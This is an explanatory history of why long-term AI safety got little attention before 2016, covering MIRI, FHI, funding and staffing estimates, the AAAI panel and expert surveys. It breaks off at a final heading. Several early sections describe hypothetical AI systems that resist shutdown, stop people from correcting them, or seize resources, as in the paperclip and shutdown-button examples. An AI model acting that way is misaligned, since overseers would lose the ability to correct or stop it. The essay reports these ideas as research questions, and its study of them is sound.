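# Why long-term AI safety got little attention from researchers and governments before 2016

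## What was the long-term safety question, and who was asking it?

Long-term AI safety is research and policy meant to prevent catastrophic harm from future artificial intelligence (AI) systems far more capable than existing ones. A few mathematicians raised the problem in the 1950s and 1960s. Half a century later, and until about 2016, few AI researchers and almost no governments were working on it.

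Long-term AI safety differs from near-term issues such as privacy, bias, liability, jobs and autonomous weapons, which involve AI systems already in use or close to it. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom made this distinction early, arguing in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) that machines with general abilities far beyond those of people would raise ethical questions quite distinct from those of existing automation.

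### The problem of goals and the problem of correction

Around 2010, the question was roughly whether the makers of machines that would exceed people at most intellectual work could give those machines goals that match what people want. It also covered whether anyone could still correct the machines or switch them off if the makers got the goals wrong.

Researchers used the term human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), for a system able to do most intellectual work about as well as a person. Bostrom used the term superintelligence for an intellect far above the best human minds in nearly every field. Neither kind of system existed. Around 2011 he wrote a handbook chapter with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of a small Californian institute devoted to long-term AI safety. The chapter, *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, discussed the safety of systems approaching human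 intelligence and of systems beyond it in separate sections.

*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) uses a bottle factory to show how a goal can go wrong. Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines, imagined a factory programmed for maximum output. It makes so many unsaleable bottles that its owner goes bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The program works exactly as written, but whoever wrote it left out that bottles are worth making only while somebody buys them.

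The owner of that factory could have stopped the machines if he had known in time. In Bostrom's later version, which uses paperclips, this remedy is no longer available. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023), a history of the field, sets out his reasoning. A superintelligent system with the sole goal of making paperclips has a reason to turn the whole Earth into a factory and to prevent people from interfering, because interference would mean fewer paperclips. Asking for one million paperclips and then a shutdown does not solve the problem, because the system can never be quite certain of its count. Every recount raises the probability that the number is right, so the system has a reason to turn the planet into a machine for counting paperclips.

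The concern about long-term safety rested on two general claims. The first, which Bostrom called the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so a very capable system would not necessarily have humane goals. The second, instrumental convergence, builds on work by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. It holds that systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same means, such as staying in operation, keeping their goals unchanged and acquiring resources, because these help with nearly any goal. A system could therefore be dangerous without hating anyone. Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute dismissed robot rebellions as science fiction and warned instead that AI systems might be indifferent to people and have other uses for the scarce resources that humans need to survive.

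Nobody knew how to specify, even in theory, a corrigible system, meaning one that people can correct without its working against them. In a 2015 paper, *Corrigibility*, Nate Soares and colleagues considered a system with a shutdown button. The designers must decide how much value the system's goal function assigns to being shut down. If that value is lower than what the system expects from carrying on, it does better by keeping people away from the button, and if the value is higher, it does better by behaving so that they have to press it. Burden and colleagues explained that making the system exactly indifferent does not solve the problem, because it then has an incentive to take large risks and to force a shutdown in all but the best outcomes.

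Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. Those who worried most thought it could be an existential risk, a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future.

The argument assumes that such systems would maximise expected utility, meaning that for each possible action, the system multiplies the value of every outcome by its probability, adds up the products, and takes the action with the highest total. Many AI programs do something like this within a small task. People are the most generally intelligent species known but do not obviously do it at all, so Burden and colleagues concluded that human-level intelligence does not require it. They left open whether a superintelligence would work this way. They also noted that defining superintelligence as something that always outsmarts people is almost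 enough to make the problem look hopeless.

### Turing, Wiener and Good

These concerns predate 2010. In 1951, the British mathematician Alan Turing wrote that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip human powers, and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control" (quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Luke Muehlhauser's 2012 timeline of early ideas).

Wiener cited a checkers program that learned to beat its programmer in 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction. He took this as evidence against the popular belief that nothing comes out of a machine except what somebody put in. His main worry was speed. If a machine acts faster than its operators can follow, they may not know when to turn it off until the damage is done, so they had better be sure beforehand that its purpose is the one they really want.

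The statistician I. J. Good proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion, a hypothetical process in which AI systems design better AI systems, so that capability rises very fast. Good (1966) reasoned that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine better than any person at all such activities could design a still better one. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good also guessed when this would happen, and his dates proved wrong. Muehlhauser (2016), a study of past AI forecasts, found that he guessed 1978 in a 1962 text and by 1970 had moved his guess to 1994, give or take ten years.

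### AI research from 2000 to 2014

By then, the AI researchers who might have taken up Good's condition had moved away from general intelligence. Some founders of the field in the 1950s and 1960s expected human-level AI within a few decades. Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts discussed it as a medium-term possibility, partly because they had learned from the failure of that early optimism. Researchers turned to expert systems, programs that did one specialist job, such as configuring orders for new computers. Funding and confidence fell in two "AI winters", in the mid-1970s and in the late 1980s to early 1990s, after promised results failed to appear.

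By 2000, nearly all AI research was on narrow AI, which is built for one task or a small range of tasks. A researcher might spend a career on speech recognition, machine translation, or planning a robot's movements. The work was usually done in university computer science departments, where a professor and a handful of doctoral students relied largely on public grants. In the United States, the grants came mainly from the National Science Foundation and DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency. In Europe, they came mainly from national research councils and the European Union.

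Researchers published mainly at annual peer-reviewed conferences. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, ran one. Others, such as NIPS and ICML, focused on machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs improve from data. In much of this work, researchers competed on benchmarks, which are shared sets of test problems with a fixed scoring method. In the ImageNet challenge, which began in 2010, programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, and the team whose program had the lowest error rate won.

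Developers of programs like spam filters had little reason to think about control. When a filter made a mistake, an email went to the wrong folder, where someone could find it, and nobody had to ask whether the filter would stop people from correcting it.

Deep learning sped up progress in the field from 2012. A neural network is a program with many numerical connections, which are adjusted by training on examples; a deep network arranges them in many layers. The basic idea was decades old, but researchers needed faster hardware to build networks large enough to win competitions. A University of Toronto group entered one in the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition challenge and got about 15 per cent of the images wrong, against about 26 per cent for the next best entry. The computing power behind leading systems had doubled roughly every two years since 1960, according to Burden and colleagues;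 in the years after 2012 it doubled every few months.

Companies recruited experts in neural networks. Google bought the Toronto group's start-up in 2013 and the London company DeepMind early in 2014. Facebook hired Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, in late 2013 to lead a new laboratory. DeepMind was unusual because its founders openly aimed to build general intelligence. The systems remained narrow, and developers generally trained a separate network for each task.

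### The Singularity Institute

For most of these years, only two small organisations housed work on the long-term question. The older, MIRI, began with nearly the opposite purpose. By its own account, Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. "Singularity" meant a hypothetical point at which technological change becomes too rapid to comprehend. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had popularised the term in a 1993 essay.

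Within about three years Yudkowsky concluded that such an AI would not share human values unless somebody worked out how to instil them, and the institute turned most of its research to that problem. The change may have been less abrupt than that. Burden and colleagues described an institute that had wanted from the start to build advanced AI safely, and they could not say exactly when it stopped trying to speed up its arrival.

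In his early proposals, Yudkowsky was hopeful that people could control a superintelligence by making it a "Friendly AI", a system whose actions are on the whole benevolent and beneficial to humanity, and which refines its idea of friendliness through experience. He proposed that it serve humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", meaning what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, wherever those wishes agree. He offered this more as a design philosophy than a blueprint, and questions such as how much agreement would be enough remained unsettled.

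The institute then put much of its effort into getting people to take the problem seriously. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, later studied the institute and understood that its main work for several years had been public writing, contact with intellectuals and the Singularity Summit. The summit was an annual conference, held from 2006 to 2012, that also covered robotics, brain-computer interfaces and regenerative medicine. Yudkowsky wrote a long series of blog posts on reasoning, decision theory, morality and AI. LessWrong, an online forum where much of the early discussion took place, grew out of these posts.

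The institute turned to technical research late. After the 2012 summit it sold the conference to Singularity University, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a wiki. On 30 January 2013 it took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its executive director announced the change in *We are now the "Machine Intelligence Research Institute" (MIRI)* (Muehlhauser, 2013), and said one reason was that the new name fitted the shift towards technical work. From then on MIRI concentrated on foundational mathematical problems, held workshops for researchers from various backgrounds, and paid for groups elsewhere to run workshops.

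### The Future of Humanity Institute

The other organisation, Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), was part of Oxford University. In 2005 James Martin gave the university more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history. A small part of it paid for FHI, according to the profile *The Misfit Prodigy*. Bostrom wanted a place where a few people could work full-time on the largest questions about humanity's prospects.

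FHI did not focus mainly on AI at first. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) is the fullest account, written by an insider who warned that it is neither unbiased nor complete. It is easier to believe on this point because the point does not flatter FHI. In its early years, FHI had three salaried researchers besides its director. Its first large project, funded by the European Union, was on the ethics of human enhancement, which means using technology to improve people's abilities. FHI members had long discussed existential risk from AI, but it was not yet a core part of their academic research. AI was one of several topics at their 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, where Yudkowsky was one of the speakers.

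With FHI busy elsewhere and the Singularity Institute largely occupied with outreach, the question probably had very few full-time technical researchers anywhere before 2010.

In those years FHI worked on field-building, which means deliberately creating a research field through grants, meetings, jobs, research agendas and training. Sandberg described a habit of picking up a neglected topic, showing that researchers could make progress on it, and handing it on once others took an interest. A 2007 workshop on whole brain emulation, the idea of copying the structure of a brain into software, led to a technical roadmap the next year.

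AI became a major focus for FHI from about 2010, partly by accident. Bostrom had started a book on existential risk in 2009, and the chapter on AI grew too long for it. In January 2011 FHI held its first conference explicitly about AI. Demis Hassabis of the newly founded DeepMind gave a talk, and an early manuscript of Bostrom's AI book circulated. FHI hired Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012 as technical AI safety researchers. Armstrong had already written on how to make a system indifferent to certain facts about the world, the approach that has problems with the shutdown button. In 2012 he, Sandberg and Bostrom published a study of "oracle" AI, a system that people keep isolated and use only to answer questions.

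Contact with mainstream AI researchers grew slowly. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, gave the keynote at *Philosophy and Theory of AI*, a conference that FHI hosted in September 2013. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which had begun as a chapter, came out the following year.

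## How much attention did it get before 2016?

In 2015, the organisations that openly worked on long-term AI safety spent a total of about $3.3 million on it. The US government, by its own estimate, spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research and development that year, roughly 335 times as much. Perhaps ten people worked full-time on the technical problem of long-term safety. All of these numbers are rough, and the $3.3 million could be many times larger under a wider definition of safety work.

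### Money

Donors gave MIRI $1,237,557 in 2014, according to MIRI's *2014 review* (2015). Investments, e-book sales and other small sources brought in about $109,000 more. Five donors, the largest of them the Thiel Foundation, supplied about 45 per cent of the contributions. The year before, one gift of about $525,000 from a new donor, Jed McCaleb, made up about two-fifths of the total. MIRI's income therefore reflects what a few wealthy people thought more than how widely the concern had spread.

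The best figure for FHI's budget comes from Open Philanthropy's August 2015 review, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It gives about £700,000 (about $1 million) for 2013, based on notes of a conversation. That budget covered all of FHI's work, including work unrelated to AI. The review also lists three other organisations interested in the subject, all too new to have a budget figure.

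Sebastian Farquhar tried to estimate total spending on AI safety in *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a guest article for AI Impacts, which collects data on the future of AI. He included organisations that explicitly worked to reduce existential risk from superintelligence, and estimated what they spent in the year the work took place. Where only part of an organisation's work qualified, he counted only that part.

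| Spending, $ million (Farquhar's estimates) | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical work, non-profits | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.84 |
| Technical work, companies | 0 | 0.70 | 1.60 |
| Technical work, universities | 0 | 0 | 1.22 |
| Strategy | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.50 |
| Ethics, outreach and other | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Total | 1.75 | 3.28 | 6.56 |

The 2014 column lists only two organisations, MIRI at $0.95 million and FHI at $0.80 million. Their published figures total more, about $2.2 million, but that sum uses MIRI's income rather than its spending and FHI's budget for all subjects. The $0.80 million may still overstate FHI's spending on AI safety, because it is most of the institute's budget and Farquhar described the work there as mainly "macrostrategy", a broad term for research on humanity's long-run prospects.

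The company figures are much less reliable. Farquhar asked around about how much time individual researchers spent on safety and multiplied it by $300,000 per person per year, a figure intended to cover salary, overheads and computing. For 2015, his spreadsheet lists $400,000 for DeepMind and $150,000, or half a researcher for a year, for each of Google Brain (Google's deep learning group) and OpenAI (a new laboratory in San Francisco). The OpenAI figure is almost certainly too high, because OpenAI did not launch until December 2015.

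The total depends more on when the money is counted than on any of these guesses. In 2015 Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute, a Boston non-profit, $10 million for research grants. Farquhar assumed that the researchers who won grants spent none of the money in 2015 and 37 per cent of it in 2016. Counting the whole gift in 2015 gives about $13 million for that year, four times Farquhar's total. His method measures work better, because a university can take months to pass a grant on to the people who will spend it.

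Farquhar also wrote that more than 50 organisations had safety programmes in 2016, but his spreadsheet lists 45 programmes at just over 30 organisations. Most of the programmes were academic projects that spent less than $100,000 that year.

His total for 2015 equals 0.3 per cent of the $1.1 billion from the US government. In 2016 the federal figure was about $1.2 billion, on preliminary estimates, and safety spending equalled a little over 0.5 per cent of that. Hardly any of the safety money came from the government, so these percentages compare two separate amounts and are not shares of the federal money.

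Safety spending looks less tiny when compared with a narrower budget. According to AI Impacts' *Funding of AI Research*, the National Science Foundation's division for Information and Intelligent Systems spent $184.87 million in 2014 and $194.58 million in 2015. Only one of its three programmes, Robust Intelligence, was mainly about AI. If that programme received a third of the money, which is a guess, it had about $62 million in 2014 and $65 million in 2015. Safety spending would then have equalled about 3 per cent of its budget in 2014 and 5 per cent in 2015.

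There is no good total for company spending on AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Presentation on AI Risk Status* described most AI funding as private and hard to tally. The available figures cover only investments in AI start-ups, as counted by the data company CB Insights and repeated by AI Impacts without checking. Investors put about $5 billion into these firms in 2016, about 60 per cent more than the year before, which implies roughly $3.1 billion in 2015. Adding the federal money brings the total to $4.2 billion, or nearly $1,300 for every dollar spent on safety.

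That ratio could be too high or too low. Much of the start-up money went to firms that applied known methods to advertising or health care and did little research. But the sum also leaves out what Google, Facebook, Microsoft and others spent on their own laboratories, and what every government except the American one spent. To give some idea of the scale, Google paid more than $400 million for DeepMind, enough to fund MIRI's and FHI's safety work at the 2014 rate for more than 220 years.

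### People

MIRI began 2014 with one full-time technical researcher and had four by March 2015. It had six at the start of 2016, according to its *End-of-the-year fundraiser and grant successes* (2016). FHI had hired two, and Farquhar's figure for companies in 2015 would pay for a little over two more. Adding these to MIRI's six gives the estimate of ten, which could easily be wrong by three or four.

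A year later the number had grown slightly. At the end of 2016 Farquhar counted seven research fellows at MIRI and the equivalent of three or four full-time researchers at DeepMind, most of whom had just arrived. He thought OpenAI and Google Brain had the equivalent of 0.5 to 1.5. Some of the company staff had already worked on the problem at MIRI, FHI or similar groups.

In 2014, Muehlhauser and Jonah Sinick tried to estimate for MIRI how many AI researchers there were, and found very different figures. The Computational Intelligence Society of the IEEE, an engineers' association, had about 7,000 members. Microsoft's academic search engine listed about 260,000 people who had published on AI, including people who had written very little. Ten safety researchers would amount to one for every 700 members of the society, or one for every 26,000 people on Microsoft's list.

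The figure of 7,000 is probably closer to the number of people who did AI research for a living. It also fits a later guess in the online discussion *How much funding and researchers were in AI and AI safety*. One contributor guessed that roughly 10,000 people were working to advance AI, and would have been surprised to be wrong by more than a factor of ten. Another counted 37 safety-focused researchers in September 2018, excluding MIRI's. If the 10,000 is right, safety researchers were at least 0.4 per cent of the total by then.

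People besides full-time staff were also involved. Volunteers in 14 groups around the world ran workshops under MIRI's name, and around 85 people had attended at least one. FHI's philosophers worked on strategy, and a few professors worked on the problem part-time. But few of these people knew much about the methods behind the progress in AI. Open Philanthropy found in 2015 that very little of the attention came from researchers with substantial expertise in machine learning, and MIRI's research programme placed little emphasis on deep learning.

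### Papers

Publication counts are the least reliable of the three measures, because the search engines of the time had no category for safety. MIRI alone released 10 technical papers and reports in 2013, seven of them unusually short reports that followed a single workshop. In 2014 it released 14, one of them a series of blog posts.

The rest of the field published far more. Muehlhauser and Sinick found 106 journals devoted to AI, or 172 including the neighbouring fields of language, machine learning and computer vision. A Google Scholar search for "artificial intelligence" returned 52,500 items from 2012. MIRI's 14 papers come to less than 0.03 per cent of that number. Doubling them to allow for FHI and everyone else gives about 0.05 per cent.

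This percentage is unreliable because many of the 52,500 items only mention AI, and many AI papers never use the phrase. The 14 papers MIRI had written are also weak evidence of attention if most AI researchers had never seen one. The number of AI publications was growing by about 50 per cent every five years, so safety papers had to increase at the same rate to keep their share.

### What counts as safety work?

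Farquhar left out people who worked on verification, control, auditing or transparency for reasons other than long-term risk, partly because their relevance is hard to judge and their budgets are hard to find. Verification means proving that a system satisfies formal requirements, for example that a program controlling an aircraft never issues two contradictory commands. Robotics researchers worked on a different kind of safety, such as making sure that a factory robot stops when somebody steps into its path.

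Whether he counted a project depended partly on who funded it. After the Future of Life Institute made its grants, his spreadsheet included a Carnegie Mellon project on faster verification and a Melbourne project on the security of machine learning systems. Similar work funded by an ordinary research grant in 2014 would not have appeared. University research of this kind accounts for $1.22 million of the $3.28 million increase between 2015 and 2016, so some of that increase must come from relabelling the kind of work that was already being done.

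Nobody knows how much the excluded work cost, and different possible estimates give very different totals. If 1 per cent of the US government's AI money in 2015 went to verification, robot safety and similar subjects, the total rises by $11 million to about $14 million. If 5 per cent did, the total is about $58 million, almost eighteen times Farquhar's figure.

Whether to include this money depends on what the measure is for. The excluded work should stay out of a count of people trying to prevent a catastrophe from far more capable systems, because the people doing it had other aims, but some of it belongs in an estimate of how much useful knowledge existed. Open Philanthropy consulted two machine learning researchers, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, who named several ordinary research topics that might reduce the long-term risk, such as getting programs to learn goals instead of having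 programmers write them by hand, and getting a program to recognise when its own prediction might be badly wrong.

Verification research is a less convincing example of early work on long-term AI safety. It checks whether a system meets its requirements, but the long-term worry was mostly that a system could meet them and still behave in ways nobody wanted. The Future of Life Institute's call for proposals treated this as a separate problem, called validity. Wiener's bottle factory, which makes more bottles than its owner can sell, would have passed verification despite having this problem.

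The narrow figure is therefore the fairer measure of attention to the question Bostrom and Yudkowsky were asking. By that measure, the neglect was very large. Even if Farquhar missed two-thirds of the relevant spending, the true total for 2015 was still under 1 per cent of the federal figure. This does not mean that AI researchers spent almost nothing on making their systems safe.

### Money, people and papers in 2024 and 2025

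Philanthropists gave $110 million to $130 million a year to AI safety as of 2024, according to the Longterm Wiki, a reference site. That is 60 to 75 times what MIRI and FHI spent in 2014. The wiki's figure comes from *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, which was updated in January 2025. The figure excludes what AI companies and governments spend on their own safety teams, and both had become large employers in the field.

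The wiki also lists the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time staff in 2025. About 600 did technical work, compared with about ten in 2015, and the other 500 worked on policy, forecasting and advocacy. Only five of the 70 technical organisations on the underlying list existed before 2016. *A genealogy of AI safety* reports that founders started a record 24 new ones in 2024.

These headcounts are estimates from organisations' websites, and people who worked at those organisations soon found errors. The list gives the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley ten technical staff, but one of its researchers put the number at about eighteen. It includes 25 people at a Cambridge centre, though perhaps only a quarter of them worked on the relevant subjects. The list also misses most of the researchers who do safety work at universities and companies without calling it that.

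What counts as AI safety work has also changed. Many of the 600 technical staff study faults in language models already in use, such as ways of tricking a model into ignoring its rules, and Farquhar might not have counted some of them. The AI field also grew enormously over the same decade, so a sixtyfold increase in people working on safety does not mean that safety's share of the field rose sixtyfold.

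The number of papers can only be roughly inferred from the headcount. If each of the 600 technical staff wrote just one paper a year, they would produce more than forty times as many as MIRI released in 2014. Hardly any would come from MIRI or FHI, which did nearly all the work back then, because FHI closed in 2024 and MIRI had by then turned mainly to advocacy.

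## What did AI researchers think of it?

In 2015, perhaps ten people worked full-time on long-term AI safety. A small number of other AI researchers had examined the concern and rejected it, and many more had probably never thought seriously about it. In a 2016 survey of machine learning researchers, 70 per cent called the problem at least moderately important, but 63 per cent thought working on it at that time was less valuable than working on other problems in AI.

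### The AAAI panel of 2008–2009

The Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures left the clearest record of researchers who considered the concern and rejected it. Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher who was then president of AAAI, convened the panel in 2008 and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI lists 25 members, including the chairs and prominent mainstream AI researchers such as Tom Mitchell, Barbara Grosz, Sebastian Thrun and Andrew Ng. None of the members came from the Singularity Institute or FHI.

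Horvitz asked the members to respond to fears that people might lose control of intelligent machines. Their terms of reference mention Good's intelligence explosion, Vinge's singularity, popular films and Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics, but not Bostrom or Yudkowsky, who had both been writing about the problem for several years.

The members divided into three subgroups. David McAllester, a computer scientist in Chicago, chaired the subgroup on the pace of progress and on control. A second worked on shorter-term challenges, such as privacy and the possibility that criminals would build malware that learns about its victims. The third covered ethical and legal questions, including who is liable when an autonomous system makes a costly mistake. After several months of email and telephone calls, 19 of the 25 members met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on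 the Californian coast. The chairs chose it partly to recall the 1975 meeting there on recombinant DNA.

That August the chairs, Horvitz and Selman, published an interim report a few pages long, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009). They wrote that members were, on the whole, sceptical about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and large-scale loss of control. McAllester's subgroup suggested telling people outside the field that radical outcomes were unlikely, explaining why scientists felt comfortable, and turning public attention towards more actionable, shorter-term challenges. Some members thought that non-experts felt a growing urgency, which they connected with the book *The Singularity Is Near* and a forthcoming film of the same name.

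In this advice, the members treated the concern largely as a public misunderstanding, but they also agreed that more research would be valuable on understanding and verifying the range of things a complex system might do, to reduce unexpected outcomes. Some also wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" properly and separate its possible forms, because this technical work would show how likely and how dangerous each form was.

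Twenty-five people are a small part of a field of perhaps 7,000, and they doubted two quite specific claims: that machines would rapidly redesign themselves, and that people would lose control of them on a large scale. Horvitz and Selman did not discuss a machine that follows wrong instructions exactly, which was the problem Wiener raised and an important part of Bostrom's argument. They also reported the scepticism without explaining the reasoning behind it. The closest they came was to remark that AI scientists openly called the field's progress somewhat disappointing, which was a fair description in 2009, three years before the Toronto group's success in the ImageNet challenge.

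The members did not all agree, either. McAllester, who chaired the subgroup on control, thought it inevitable that fully automated machines would design better versions of themselves, according to a newspaper article quoted in *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a collection of researchers' opinions on the blog Slate Star Codex. He evidently did not regard self-improving machines as science fiction, though he could still have expected the process to be slow or easy to control.

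Two other members gave their views in 2014 to GiveWell, an American charity evaluator that was looking into the risks of AI. According to GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Mitchell on February 19, 2014* (2014), Mitchell thought the risk was probably not a significant concern for the next 20 to 40 years, and was less serious than computer viruses or the handling of private data. He could imagine a threat arising by accident in the very long run, and he thought AI researchers should give it at least a little thought. He knew of little focused discussion of the risk apart from the AAAI panel.

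GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014* (2014) records Dietterich, of Oregon State University, saying that the panel's Asilomar meeting was interesting but had not produced many concrete results. He doubted that runaway self-improvement was likely but did not rule it out, and he thought these questions needed much more investigation. Mitchell, also a sceptic who had thought about the subject, wanted more work on it too.

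### The One Hundred Year Study

Horvitz felt that many of the panel's topics were too large for one group to settle, and early in 2014 he proposed to Stanford University a programme that would revisit them for a century. Stanford accepted in June. A standing committee would recruit a new study panel every five years to assess the state of AI and its effects on people and society.

Horvitz's framing memo, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2014), listed 18 topics, including loss of control. He asked whether this could happen, how, and what research would help people understand or prevent it. He thought fears about it should be addressed even if they were unwarranted, because a study might show that it couldn't happen or find ways to make it less likely. Under another topic, he raised the concern that premature fear of losing control might slow or stop beneficial AI research.

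The memo is more open-minded than the 2009 interim report, which advised reassuring the public. It also supports Dietterich's point about results. Horvitz listed methods for specifying and verifying the safe behaviour of autonomous systems as a separate topic, noted that the AAAI panel had discussed it, and wrote that much remained to be done.

*Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, published in September 2016 by the first study panel of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". It said that nobody had developed machines with self-sustaining long-term goals and intent, and that nobody was likely to in the near future. Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, chaired the 17-member panel. The study's standing committee had asked the panel to consider AI in a typical North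 American city up to 2030, and the members concentrated on eight areas of life, including transport, health care, education and employment. For research on the effects of AI, they recommended more resources for work on fairness, security, privacy and social impact, which are mostly near-term issues.

Most people who worried about long-term safety could have accepted that finding, because few of them thought the danger was imminent. A study that stops at 2030 cannot show whether a system built in 2050 would be safe. But the members also wrote in their overview that a race of superhuman robots was probably not even possible. With that, they rejected the premise of the concern, although they described it the way films do.

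The 2016 finding also adds less independent evidence than it seems to, because many of the same people were consulted both times. Five of the 17 members (Stone, Oren Etzioni, Sarit Kraus, David Parkes and Milind Tambe) had served on the AAAI panel, as had four of the seven people on the standing committee, including Horvitz and Mitchell. Surveys are needed to find out what the thousands of other researchers thought.

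### Early polls, and Müller and Bostrom's survey

Surveys of AI researchers about the long-term future were rare. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, described one that Donald Michie, a pioneer of British AI, had reported in 1973. It covered 67 computer scientists in Britain and the United States who worked in or near AI. One question was about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

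Müller and Bostrom also obtained unpublished votes from a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College that marked the field's fiftieth anniversary. The audience included many prominent researchers as well as graduate students. The organisers asked for the earliest date at which machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who voted, 41 per cent chose "more than 50 years" and another 41 per cent chose "never". So two years before the AAAI panel began, more than four-fifths of the voters thought such machines were at least half a century away.

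Interest in such polls grew slowly after that. According to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), researchers had run eleven surveys since 2006, only four of which were published in academic outlets. Some were very small, such as one at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence. It had 21 respondents, who had chosen to attend a meeting about building the technology they were asked to forecast.

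Müller and Bostrom, both at FHI, tried to reach beyond such enthusiasts. Between November 2012 and May 2013 they sent a short questionnaire to four groups with about 550 members in all. They defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, which is close to the usual meaning of human-level AI. They coined the term because they expected familiar ones, such as "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence", to make respondents think of particular groups and opinions.

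They asked by what year respondents thought there would be a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of such a machine existing. They also asked respondents to rate its long-run effect on humanity by dividing 100 percentage points among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance | Average probability of a bad or extremely bad outcome |
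|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 35% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 36% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 19% |
| The 100 most-cited AI researchers | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 21% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 31% |

Müller and Bostrom reported that respondents overall saw a chance of about one in three that the development would turn out badly. That figure depends heavily on who replied. The conferences in the first two rows, which Müller and Bostrom or their institute organised, supplied 115 of the 170 replies. Among the most-cited researchers, the figure was about one in five. Their average probability of an existential catastrophe was 8 per cent, against 24 per cent in the group interested in general intelligence. They also gave only a 50 per cent chance that machines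 would greatly surpass people within 30 years of reaching the human level, against 90 per cent in the general intelligence group.

Even 8 per cent is a high probability of catastrophe for researchers to assign to something their own field might produce. But 71 of the 100 did not reply, and nobody knows what they thought. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a veteran critic of AI who had been a keynote speaker at one of the conferences, declined to take part, telling Müller and Bostrom that "even just formulating such a questionnaire is biased and is a waste of time." Others may not have replied for the same reason, or because they had no opinion or were busy.

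Müller and Bostrom checked whether people who hadn't answered their survey were more sceptical than those who had. They picked 28 non-respondents at random from two of the groups and pressed them by email to answer, and three did. The two from the most-cited group expected human-level AI earlier than the group's original respondents had. This gave no sign that non-respondents were more sceptical, but two people are too few to show much either way.

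### Etzioni's poll of AAAI Fellows

Etzioni, by then head of the Allen Institute for AI, distrusted Bostrom's surveys and commissioned one of his own. In March 2016 AAAI sent 193 of its Fellows a single question on his behalf, giving Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asking when "we" would achieve it. Fellows are honoured for their contributions to the field, usually over at least ten years. Eighty replied (41 per cent). According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019), nobody chose the next 10 years, 7.5 per cent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent chose more than 25 years, and 25 per cent chose never.

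In September Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* and argued that few experts considered AI a threat to humanity. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell objected in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that he had not asked anybody about a threat. They explained that Etzioni had treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and had concluded that people who chose that answer were not worried. Russell had chosen it himself, so he was counted as unworried even though he had been warning about the risk in public.

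Dafoe and Russell were right about this, because a person can expect superintelligence in 40 years and still think preparations should start now, just as a person can worry now about the climate of 2060. They also pointed out that Etzioni could have used the same numbers for a headline saying that 75 per cent of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable. Their own counter-evidence was thin, though. They cited Müller and Bostrom's finding that more than half of the most-cited researchers who replied gave at least a 15 per cent chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. Only 29 of those researchers replied, so this could be as few as 15 people.

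At the end of the exchange, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He said he and his critics agreed that claims about the risk should rest on data.

In his poll, 20 Fellows, a quarter of the respondents, answered that superintelligence would "never" be built, and so rejected the premise of the safety concern. The Fellows were a senior group, and most had begun their careers before deep learning succeeded. The other three-quarters of respondents accepted that superintelligence would come, but the poll doesn't show whether they thought it would be dangerous or had ever considered the question.

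### The 2016 survey of machine learning researchers

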